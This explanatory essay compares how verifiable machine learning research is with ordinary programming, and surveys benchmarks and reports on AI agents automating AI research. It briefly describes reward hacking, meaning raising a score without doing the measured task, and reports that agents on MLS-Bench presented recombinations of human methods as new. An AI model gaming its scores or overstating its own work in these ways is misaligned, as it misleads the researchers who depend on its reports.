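# How checkable machine learning research is, compared with ordinary coding

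## What can be checked in a program and in a research project

Machine learning research is the search for better ways of building and training AI systems. Researchers do most of it in code, but its results are harder to check than those of ordinary programming. A programmer can often run tests and find out in seconds whether a program works. A researcher may need weeks of computing to support a claim to have found a better training method, and even then colleagues may reasonably doubt it.

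AI systems have improved quickly at programming, where tests can score their attempts, and many people now ask how much of AI research the same systems could take over. Some expect a self-improving software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce the next AI, which then does the same faster, without needing more hardware. How far this loop could go depends partly on how much of the research has a usable verifier. A verifier is any procedure for telling whether an output is good, such as a test suite, a benchmark score or a panel of experts. A task is verifiable when someone can check its result cheaply, quickly and with little dispute, by a procedure that is hard to fool.

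### What a test suite does for a program

A sorting function takes a list such as 5, 2, 9, 2 and returns the same items in order, as 2, 2, 5, 9. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the function on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A programmer would try an empty list, a list with one item, a list already in order, a list in reverse order, and perhaps a few thousand random lists. The programmer doesn't need to know the right answers for the random lists in advance, because the test only has to confirm that no item is larger than the one after it and that the output contains exactly the items that went in. Both checks are necessary, since a function that always returned an empty list would always pass the first.

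Checking that a list is in order also takes much less work than sorting it. A computer needs 999,999 comparisons to confirm that a million items are in order, but may need about nineteen million to sort them with mergesort, a standard method. Writing the tests takes effort, but the programmer only has to do it once. In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei describes this as front-loading, because good test cases prepared in advance let anyone quickly check any number of proposed solutions.

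Passing a test suite does not prove that a program is correct. A series of posts on binary search (a method of finding an item in a sorted list) in Communications of the ACM centred on the fact that one failing input is enough to reject a program, while accepting it as correct takes an argument. Testing every input is infeasible, because there are 2^320 possible lists of just ten 32-bit integers. Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in the binary search he had written for the Java programming language, which had gone unnoticed for about nine years. The code found the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum, and on lists of roughly a billion items the sum grew too large to store as a positive number. The same fault affects mergesort, a sorting method, so a sorting function can pass every sensible test and still be wrong, though only in circumstances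 that most of its users will never meet.

### What a training run produces

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, a computer repeatedly feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how wrong its outputs are (the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if that probability is always one quarter.

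A network can lower its loss on the training examples by memorising them, so researchers measure its loss on a held-out set of data that it was not trained on. They also use benchmarks, which David Owen defines in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), a study based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, as sets of reusable problems with a straightforward scoring procedure. A model's loss can improve without its benchmark score improving. For example, a model may predict text slightly better than its predecessor but solve no more mathematics problems.

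Two runs of the same training code can give different results, because training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a different seed gives a somewhat different result.

Developers train a large language model in phases. Pre-training is the long phase in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this "base model" into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes a post-training pipeline that includes supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of instructions followed well, preference optimisation on pairs of answers (one chosen, one rejected), and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts reasoning tasks and the training procedure reinforces what scored well.

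A research counterpart to the sorting function is the claim that *training method B beats training method A*. In this example, A is the method a laboratory uses now, and B differs from it in one respect, such as the size of the parameter updates at each point in the run.

### The stages of a research project

Owen's interviewees described a cycle of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, along with reading and communication. A slightly finer breakdown, with a final decision added, is choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, interpreting the result, and deciding whether to use the method in a large model. The order is loose, and a bug halfway through can start a smaller cycle with its own hypotheses and experiments. Published accounts omit much of this. The introduction to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*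 (2025), a guide to training language models, says that papers show polished results and leave out the late-night debugging and the sudden spikes in the loss.

Choosing the question is trivial for the sorting function, because somebody needs a list in order and one sentence can specify what that means. For the training method, a researcher has to pick one change out of the hundreds that might help, and cannot test at that point whether the pick is a good one. The closest check is how the project turns out months later, and even that does not show what the other ideas would have yielded. Researchers call skill at making this choice "research taste". Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of this kind of planning, although they seem to spend little dedicated time on it.

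Designing an experiment means deciding how large a model to train, on what data, for how long, and how to measure success. Full-size training costs too much to do routinely, so researchers start small. One heading in the Hugging Face guide is "Every big model starts with a small ablation". An ablation is a run in which the researcher changes or removes one component to see what difference it makes. A colleague can check a design for known mistakes, such as training the two methods on different data or with different amounts of computing power, or spending longer tuning one of them. But no checklist can settle whether a small model's results will hold for a large one. The equivalent decision for a programmer is which sorting algorithm to use, and textbooks mostly answer that.

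The two examples are partly alike at the coding stage. Code for a training run can crash, and tests can confirm that its parts fit together. But Andrej Karpathy (2019), in *A recipe for training neural networks*, warned that training often fails silently. He wrote that the mistakes tend to be logical ones and "very tricky to unit test", which means checking one small part of a program at a time. In one of his examples, a programmer adds mirror images to a set of training pictures but forgets to mirror the labels. The network may still work fairly well, because it can learn to detect the mirrored pictures and flip its own answers. A wrong setting seldom stops a run. Most of the time, Karpathy wrote, the network trains but performs a bit worse.

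When a project compares a new method with a baseline, a bug in the new method's code can make a good idea look useless, and a bug in the baseline's code can make a worthless idea look like a discovery. Neither bug produces an error message. Visible errors are far easier to deal with. According to Owen's summary of the interviews, debugging is among the easier tasks to automate, partly because a fix is easier to verify.

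Running a sorting function's tests takes a moment, but a training run takes anywhere from minutes for a toy model to months for the largest, and someone has to check throughout that the loss keeps falling and the machines keep working. Much of this monitoring is repetitive, and Owen also lists it among the easier tasks to automate, but warns that it may demand high reliability. Method B can train without problems and still be no improvement.

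The researcher must then interpret the results. The sorting function needs little interpretation, because its tests either pass or show which inputs failed. Suppose that B ends with a held-out loss of 2.31 and A with 2.33. B may be better, or it may have had a lucky seed, which the researcher can rule out only by repeating both runs, sometimes many times. B's settings may also have had more tuning, the code for A may have a bug, or some of the held-out text may have slipped into the training data. Owen lists this kind of analysis among the tasks that are harder to automate, because it takes deep reasoning in new situations.

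The boundary is blurry. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), divides AI research into "scientist" and "engineer" tasks and lists the interpretation of unexpected results under the scientist. But when it sorts Owen's categories into the same two groups, it puts "analyzing results" under the engineer. Reading a number off a chart and explaining it are different tasks, and only the first is easy to check.

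The last stage is the decision to use B in a frontier-scale run, a training run near the largest size any developer can train. A programmer who adopts a bad sorting function can usually restore the old one within hours. A laboratory that adopts B commits a large share of its computing power for weeks or months, and is unlikely to train the model again with A to compare them. It will probably have changed several other things too. If the model turns out well, the laboratory learns that the changes work together, which is weaker evidence about B than the small experiments were meant to provide.

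### Five properties of a good check

A good check is cheap, fast, unambiguous, hard to fool, and faithful to the goal. The two examples compare as follows.

| Property | The sorting function | "B beats A" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Costs almost nothing once someone has written the tests | Takes at least two training runs, and more to rule out luck |
| Fast | Seconds | Hours or days for small models, months at full size |
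| Unambiguous | Each test passes or fails | A small gap has several possible explanations |
| Hard to fool | Random lists leave little room for tricks | Extra tuning, a lucky seed or leaked data can all produce a win |
| Faithful to the goal | The tests check almost exactly what the user wants | A small model's loss stands in for a large model's ability |

The training method scores badly on each row, but the bigger problem is that the rows conflict with one another. A laboratory can check B quickly and cheaply by training two small models, but the result is only a proxy metric, a number that is easy to measure and stands in for what one wants. It can check B faithfully by training two enormous models, but that takes several months and a great deal of money to establish one fact. For sorting, a single check has all five properties at once, apart from rare failures of the kind Bloch found.

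Resistance to fooling is a separate item on the list because whoever is improving a system, human or machine, may raise the score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. This is called a scoring exploit, or reward hacking, and it need not be deliberate. For example, a researcher who tries forty versions of B and reports the best one has partly selected for luck.

Wei has his own list of five properties, which describes the tasks on which AI is easiest to train: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the result tracks quality closely, and the score is fine enough to rank one solution above another. Resistance to fooling is not a separate item, but the fourth property covers it, since a score that someone has gamed no longer tracks quality. The training method does better than the sorting function on ranking,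 because a loss is a graded number and B can score slightly better than A, while most tests of a program can only pass or fail.

Some machine learning research, unlike the claim about B, is easy to check. Owen distinguishes performance engineering, which is reworking existing code to improve something well defined, such as speed. If the task is to make a training program run faster while producing the same numbers, the check is nearly as good as the one for sorting.

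### Where the tests of real programs fall short

Most software has vaguer goals than sorting, which makes it harder to test. A well-documented example is SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks a model to fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of the bug and the code as it stood before the fix. It succeeds if its change passes hidden tests, some of which failed before the original fix and some of which already passed and must still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details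 that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name missing from the description. In 18.8%, the tests required features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other defects. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, because it is a share of only the problems that o3 tended to fail. Auditing only those problems made the auditors more likely to find tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code.

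OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions called for a single space while the hidden test expected two. This time the auditors did find tests that let incomplete repairs through. The two methods of review differed most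 on this fault, which the engineers chose as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Leading models had meanwhile gone from solving 23.3% of the tasks to 80.3% in eight months, but faulty tests accounted for some of the successes and some of the remaining failures.

Tests that are too easy to pass may be the larger problem for anyone who wants to use the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes as they would any other contribution. METR reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for the reviewers' inconsistency. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers, who did not know who had written each change, accepted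 only 68% of the human-written repairs that the projects had adopted. They rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to code that broke something else or did not fix the fault. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what AI can do today.

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a similar result with newer models. Researchers at Northwestern University tested AI agents on 112 real security bugs. The newest model stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its repairs passed the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the fix only about 61% of the time. For one bug in the PHP language, a bad patch raised an error whenever the input looked unusual, which prevented the crash but also broke legitimate uses.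 The patch passed all the tests that PHP already had and failed only the maintainers' additional test. This is roughly how programmers fix a weak check. They write one more test, which everyone can reuse at almost no cost. A laboratory that doubts its small-scale comparison of A and B has to pay for more training runs.

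## Why AI is expected to advance fastest where answers can be checked

Programmers use test suites to catch mistakes, and AI developers can also use them to train a model by rewarding it for each program that passes. The trained model can then run tests as it works, read the failures and try again. The argument that AI will advance fastest at checkable work rests on using checks both to train models and to help them correct their work, but some tasks allow only one of these uses.

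### How a check trains a model

Reinforcement learning relies on a verifier to give each of a model's attempts a reward, then makes the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt shifts the model's parameters in proportion to (*r* − *b*) ∇ln *p*, where *r* is the attempt's reward, *b* is the average reward, *p* is the probability the model gave that attempt, and ∇ln *p* is the direction that raises this probability fastest. Suppose a model tries to write a function eight times and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

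This procedure needs many verdicts, so the time each one takes matters. If training takes 100,000 scored attempts and a test suite runs in one second, one computer can score them all in 28 hours. If scoring an attempt means training a small network for a day, scoring them all takes 274 years of machine time. Accuracy also matters, because telling a good approach from a bad one takes about 43 times as many verdicts when 40% of them are wrong as when 10% are.

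Wei condensed this reasoning into "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He uses "proportional" loosely, since verifiability has no unit. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which were easy to verify. But he also notes that benchmarks without a quick, agreed check would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so we can't tell from them how much worse AI would have done on such tasks.

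Karpathy's essay *Verifiability* (November 2025) reached a similar conclusion from the history of computing. In the 1980s, programmers could automate a job if they could specify it as a routine, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers of neural networks instead write down an objective and let training find a program that meets it, so automation depends on whether they can verify the result. For this to work, a model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Karpathy expected skill at tasks that don't meet these conditions to depend on imitating human examples, or on abilities that happen to carry over. A month later, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted Karpathy's review of the year, which described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage in training language models.

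For AI to advance quickly on a checkable task, a developer also has to choose to train for it. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gave the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He attributed the improvement to a large amount of chess data OpenAI had added to the training set. He also thought that models write ugly code because training offers little or no reward for elegance, and saw no fundamental obstacle to changing that. Developers' willingness to train is unlikely to hold back AI research, since the leading laboratories have strong reasons to train models that can help build the next ones.

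### How a check helps an agent at work

An agent that can run a check itself can get a reliable result from unreliable attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 60 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and a perfect check will identify it. The effect is larger in long projects. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 97% of the time will finish only about 5% of its projects without a mistake. If a check catches every wrong step and the agent can retry each one once, the figure rises to 91%. These figures hold only if failures are independent, but a model that misunderstands a task may fail in the same way every time.

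Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes giving AI agents two software engineering (SWE) projects of a size that would take people somewhere between 3 and 30 years. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post for Redwood, an AI safety organisation, spent an hour or two writing instructions. The agents then completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months' worth of work, though the code was low-quality and had some bugs. He thinks agents do well on such projects because they can write a test suite or benchmark and then put an enormous amount of work into improving the program against it. They still make poor decisions, but the tests expose many of these, so the agents can correct course.

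Greenblatt expressed the result as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, he put the horizon on 1 March 2026 at between a month and several years. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's standard set of tasks, and he had expected it to be four times as long. He thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter. These are one researcher's estimates, drawn partly from projects he chose not to identify, so others cannot repeat the work.

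Part of the gap may come from how easily these projects divide. When the job is to rebuild an existing program that already has tests, a manager could give each member of a large team one failing test and a few days, and nobody would need to understand the whole program. An agent that finishes such a job has shown that it can do a few days' work many times over. This is valuable, but it is weak evidence about projects that can't be split up this way. Greenblatt notes that distributed systems and algorithm-heavy software are much harder to build in small steps.

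Some tasks can be checked in training but not in use. Kim, in a blog post on verifiability, gives the example of competition mathematics, where the developer has the answers to the training problems but the model must solve new problems without them. Greenblatt thinks that AI is much better at tasks an agent can check for itself than at tasks only the developer can check, and that the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is smaller. If he is right, a laboratory cannot get the full benefit just by training a model on scored research exercises, because the model would also need a way to judge its own results during a new project.

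Retrying also makes a check's errors matter more. Suppose that 5% of an agent's attempts are right, and that the check accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. If the agent retries until an attempt passes, its final answer will be wrong 49% of the time. If only 1% of its attempts are right, that rises to 83%. A check that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

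### The case that machine learning research qualifies

Nearly every experiment in machine learning is a program, so an agent can write and run it without growing cells or recruiting patients, and the result is a number. Wei's example of an idea that is slow to test is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but takes years to check. He argues that progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because people can iterate faster on digital work.

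Karpathy put the idea into practice in March 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy gave an agent the 630 lines of code that train a small language model and let it experiment for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training time. A larger but still fairly small model trained 11% faster with the same changes. One analyst summarized the method as an agent with one file to modify, one objectively testable metric, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

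Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand and thought it was in good shape. On the podcast No Priors, he said that an overnight run still found settings he had missed. He had forgotten to apply weight decay, which gently pushes parameters towards small values, to one part of the network, and he had not tuned the optimiser enough. Such settings interact, so changing one can mean changing others. He also pointed out that someone may have to try 10,000 ideas to find an improvement, but anyone else can confirm it by running the winning one.

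He claimed that a swarm of agents can research ways to improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy, such as the performance of a smaller network. Laboratories would let agents tune small models, then try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He admitted that this would be far more complex at a laboratory's scale, but called it "just engineering".

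Promoting only the best ideas from small runs to larger ones saves a lot of computing. Suppose a small run uses 1 unit of computing, a medium run 30 and a full-size run 10,000. Testing 1,000 ideas at full size would use 10 million units. Testing all of them on small models, the best 30 on medium ones and the best one at full size would use 11,900, about 840 times less. But this only works if ideas that are good at full size also do well on small models.

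Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that laboratories have used for years to search automatically for better network designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, a language model that could write arbitrary code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet. The agent does make better proposals than random variation does, but it relies on the same kind of check as AutoML. This part of machine learning research was checkable long before language models could write code, and people still had to do the rest of the work.

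### The case that it does not

Greenblatt makes very strong claims about checkable software, but he thinks little current AI research is checkable in the same way. In his view, most research at AI companies either needs expensive evaluation or takes considerable research taste to find the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result. The exceptions include building well-specified internal tools, experimenting with prompts where there is a good, cheap benchmark, and writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification, which an agent can compare on a small scale with a slow version known to be correct. Much of the work on speeding up a full-size training run is harder to check, because only expensive experiments can show whether a change is harmless.

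He was unsure about building reinforcement learning environments, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is good and unclear how much damage it does if a fairly large share are badly flawed.

The objection that a number is only a proxy also applies to neighbouring fields, including the design of databases and similar systems, which has good benchmarks. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design such systems, warns that an agent can produce code that passes its benchmark yet silently corrupts data or loses it after a crash. Testing across different workloads and failures can make one iteration take hours and a research campaign take weeks.

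A system may also score higher only because it used more computing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that beating a baseline this way does not necessarily mean the system has found a better method. It cites work on web-browsing agents in which agents with added modules for skills and memory rarely beat a plain agent with the same budget. A fair comparison therefore has to match the budgets, including the computing used to search for the method.

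No experiment can score the choice of research question. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, treats setting the direction of research as the standard example of a task that nobody can verify. A research loop can have a reliable evaluator and correct its own errors, yet still do excellent work on a question it should have abandoned. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction for other sciences. A computer can run a program, check a formal proof or repeat a calculation, but it has no comparable procedure for judging novelty or how much a result explains.

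*AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, includes a score from 1 to 5 for whether an idea's budget allows a credible check. An idea gets 1 if no meaningful test is possible and 5 if there is ample room for baselines, ablations and repeated runs. The score helps identify ideas that a team could test, but a dull idea can easily score 5.

Greenblatt also gave his agents a hard machine learning research task. By the standard of a strong professional, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, compared with months' progress on the software projects. The research task was easy and inexpensive to check, so the expense of verification cannot explain the difference. The agents were poor at finding good ideas, choosing among them and dividing their time. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments and wasted time waiting for runs to finish. This was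 a single task, and its starting point was already well optimised, which would have slowed a person too. Still, the result suggests that a good check is not enough when a task depends on having a clever idea.

### Obstacles of cost and of definition

The objections would have to be resolved in different ways. Some concern the resources needed to run a check that everyone agrees would settle the question. Others concern the lack of any agreed check, or how capable current models are.

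| Objection | What kind of obstacle it is | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive test of a training method needs a huge run | Cost | Better predictions from small runs |
| The result arrives after weeks or months | Cost | Measurements early in a run that predict how it will end |
| A loss or benchmark score is not the ability that people want | Partly definition, partly cost | Broader and more varied tests |
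| No score exists for a good question | Definition | Judges trained on how past projects turned out |
| Agents choose and interpret experiments badly | Skill of current models | Better models, or training aimed at these skills |

Cheaper hardware only partly answers the first objection, because frontier-scale runs usually grow as computing gets cheaper. A laboratory can afford to repeat last year's decisive test many times, but this year's is still expensive.

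Tests are proxies in software too, so the proxy objection distinguishes research from ordinary coding less than it seems to. The SWE-bench studies show this, as does METR (2025), which found that agents working on 18 real software tasks often wrote code that functioned correctly but wasn't easily usable as it was. The main difference is that programmers can repair a weak check far more easily than researchers can.

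The lack of a score for good questions is harder to overcome. Karpathy believes that people can make almost anything verifiable to some extent, and suggests a council of AI judges for writing. A laboratory could do the same for research proposals and train the judges on its record of successes and failures, but that record would leave out the ideas nobody tried. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that none of the workarounds for tasks without a checkable signal, including evaluating the judges themselves, is yet as reliable as running code.

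How much this matters depends on how much taste AI research needs. Greenblatt thinks using expensive compute as well as top experts do would amount to matching their research taste, which seemed to him at least several years away at early 2026's rate of progress. He suspects that taste comes mainly from pre-training and from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that pre-training improves two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. But he believes a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so engineers with mediocre taste working very fast would speed up progress considerably. People would still supply the ideas, and agents might work on large parts of a project for months.

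A similar disagreement concerns whether the mix of work is fixed. If AI did a third of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt expects roughly this pattern at first, with a moderate speed-up until companies run into another bottleneck. But laboratories could also shift towards the kinds of research that agents do well. He gives the deliberately extreme example of AI that could do easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply than people. He thinks progress would then accelerate massively, perhaps through enormous numbers of small experiments, even if AI were no better than it is now at everything else.

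### Observations that would favour either side

The most direct test of small models as a proxy would be whether agents' discoveries hold up at larger sizes. If changes that agents find on small models survive in frontier-scale runs about as often as changes that researchers pick, the proxy is good enough for most purposes. If the gains mostly disappear, or disappear once the baseline gets the same computing budget, the small-scale tests are misleading the agents. Karpathy's 11% gain is modest evidence for the proxy because it survived a move to a larger model, though that model was still far smaller than those that laboratories sell.

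Another sign would be whether skill spreads from scored tasks to unscored ones. If it does, laboratories may not need a way to score research taste, because training on mathematics and code would improve it too. Karpathy told the No Priors podcast that he saw only a little of this spread. Models that could work on a programming task for hours still told the same joke about atoms that models had told three or four years earlier. A better test would track which experiments one model family chooses over several generations, because jokes are a poor stand-in for research decisions and laboratories have little reason to train for them.

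Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is a half or a third of its horizon on METR's tasks, and that its horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon on checkable software is 40 to 60 times the horizon on typical company work. Under verifier's law, we would expect this gap to persist. If it closed as models improved, that would suggest that general ability was making up for the missing checks.

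Higher scores on existing benchmarks would be weaker evidence of AI's ability to do research that is hard to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI, notes that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering. Even *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing experiments, uses tasks designed to be easy to verify. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes, developing a solution needs only one high-end graphics processor, and the paper warns that the results may overstate performance on frontier research. Evaluators who need fast, precise scores have little choice but to use such tasks. In a slower but more informative test, agents and researchers would record which ideas they expected to work at full size, and the evaluator would compare their predictions with the results after the laboratory had trained the model.

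## Research tasks with an automatic score

Since 2024, several groups have tested AI agents on machine learning research that a program can score. The evaluators choose a measure, such as a model's accuracy or training time, and the agent tries to improve it within a budget. Agents now beat skilled people on some of these tests. Such a win is stronger evidence of research ability when the starting point was close to the best human work and when the agent could not easily improve the score without finding a better method.

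### Benchmarks with human competitors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the main tests of this kind. In RE-Bench, from 2024, agents and human experts attempt seven research-engineering problems under time limits. The agents did better than the people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR (2026) reports the same pattern for PaperBench, a test of replicating published papers, in a July note on what agents achieve for a given amount of money.

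METR uses what it calls an apple-picking model to explain why a laboratory can't double an agent's gain by running it twice, even if the agent can achieve more than a person for $1,000. Suppose agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They strip those branches quickly, so a second agent finds little left. A person picks more slowly but reaches higher, and so overtakes the agent once the budget is large enough. The model implies that agents will do less well on a problem that other agents have already worked on, but that earlier human work won't change how agents compare with people.

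RE-Bench's own results come from models that are now about two years old, so the budget at which people overtook them is weak evidence about today's agents. METR expects agents to eventually stay ahead of people at every budget. If that happened across all frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

MLE-bench, from OpenAI, has a broader human comparison. It uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The agent prepares the data, chooses and trains a model, and submits a file of predictions, which a program scores against the leaderboard from the human competition. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) puts the easiest tasks at under two hours of a person's time and the hardest at over ten. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 a system with advanced scaffolding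 (the software that runs a model's tools and manages its memory) had reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions.

The Kaggle leaderboard is a demanding standard, but a score doesn't show how the agent got it. As *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, an agent that found a good result by haphazard search gets the same score as one that reached it by reasoning.

### Post-training a small model

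PostTrainBench tests a larger piece of real laboratory work. An agent receives a base model of up to about 4 billion parameters, the name of a benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. It gets no starter code or training data. The agent's score is the score its final trained model gets on the benchmark's test questions. PostTrainBench uses four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing a correctly formatted request to another program).

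In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a small Google model to write Python functions. It collected 203,178 training examples, but its first training run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. Training on 20,000 examples instead raised the model's score from zero to 28.7%, and using 30,000 raised it to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model. The agent planned badly at first but recovered because it could check the time and its score.

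The human baseline is the official version of each model, which the developer's experts post-trained. The overall score is a weighted average in which each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1/(*official score* − *base score*), so benchmarks count more when official post-training improved their scores less. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the agents in the original paper, averaging 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones.

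Much of the rise from 7.5% came from teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily this way. The base models scored 18.1% without further training when the prompt contained a few worked examples. The gap between 18.1% and 23.2% comes entirely from function calling, where the models Opus 4.6 trained scored 75.9% and the prompted base models scored 1.7%. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training did slightly worse than a few examples in the prompt.

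Agents beat the official models in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got one model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Google had trained a general-purpose assistant, while the agent could sacrifice everything else for one score. An agent's score also depends heavily on the software that runs the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative, barely above the untrained models.

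Newer agents have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 36.5%, against 44.8% for the official version and 4.5% for the base model. It beat the official version on function calling and came within three points on science and health, but it scored only 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2% for the official version. Creative writing is one of the two benchmarks on which another language model judges the answers.

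*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores by giving agents a more structured workflow for finding data, planning and keeping records. RSI-Dojo itself generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can train models on agents' attempts at them. Wei and Karpathy described this way of using a verifier to train a skill. Future scores on PostTrainBench may therefore partly reflect practice on very similar tasks.

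### Asking for a new method

Agents can do well on Kaggle competitions and on PostTrainBench with methods that already exist. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *MLS-Bench* to test specifically whether agents can invent new ones. In each of its 140 tasks, which span 12 areas of machine learning, the agent may edit only the code for one component, such as an optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into parameter updates) or a training objective. The agent sees at least three strong human methods, and the scoring program tests the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

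For each measure, the scoring program gives the worst human method 0 and the best one 50. If the measure has no upper limit, the score for a result *x* is 100 × (2σ((*x* − *w*)/λ) − 1), where *w* is the worst human result, *b* is the best, λ = (*b* − *w*)/ln 3, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). An agent that doubles the best method's lead over the worst one scores 80. The program then takes the geometric mean across settings, which lowers the score of a method that works only in some of them. For example, scores of 60, 60 and 5 have a geometric mean of 26 and an ordinary average of 42.

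The best human methods average 42.6 rather than 50, because no single method wins on every measure. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to them, with 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after up to three tests. It beat the human methods in robotics and in optimisation but was well behind in trustworthy learning and in AI for science. Lyu and colleagues also had experts examine the submissions, who found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the result as new. Genuinely new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should help.

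These models date from early 2026, and in the main experiment they could test only three versions of each method and had no web search. More attempts raised the scores on simple tasks, but the gains soon stopped.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Karpathy's autoresearch loop, in which an agent repeatedly edited a small training program, had a single score and no human opponent. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also has a language model propose changes to code, then tests each version automatically and develops the best ones further. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it has improved solutions to mathematical and computing problems. METR mentions its speed-up of GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on graphics processors. Gains in this kind of performance engineering are easy to check, and a faster kernel shortens every training run that uses it. But METR cautions that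 such reports favour successes, and that it is hard to estimate how much human effort each one is worth.

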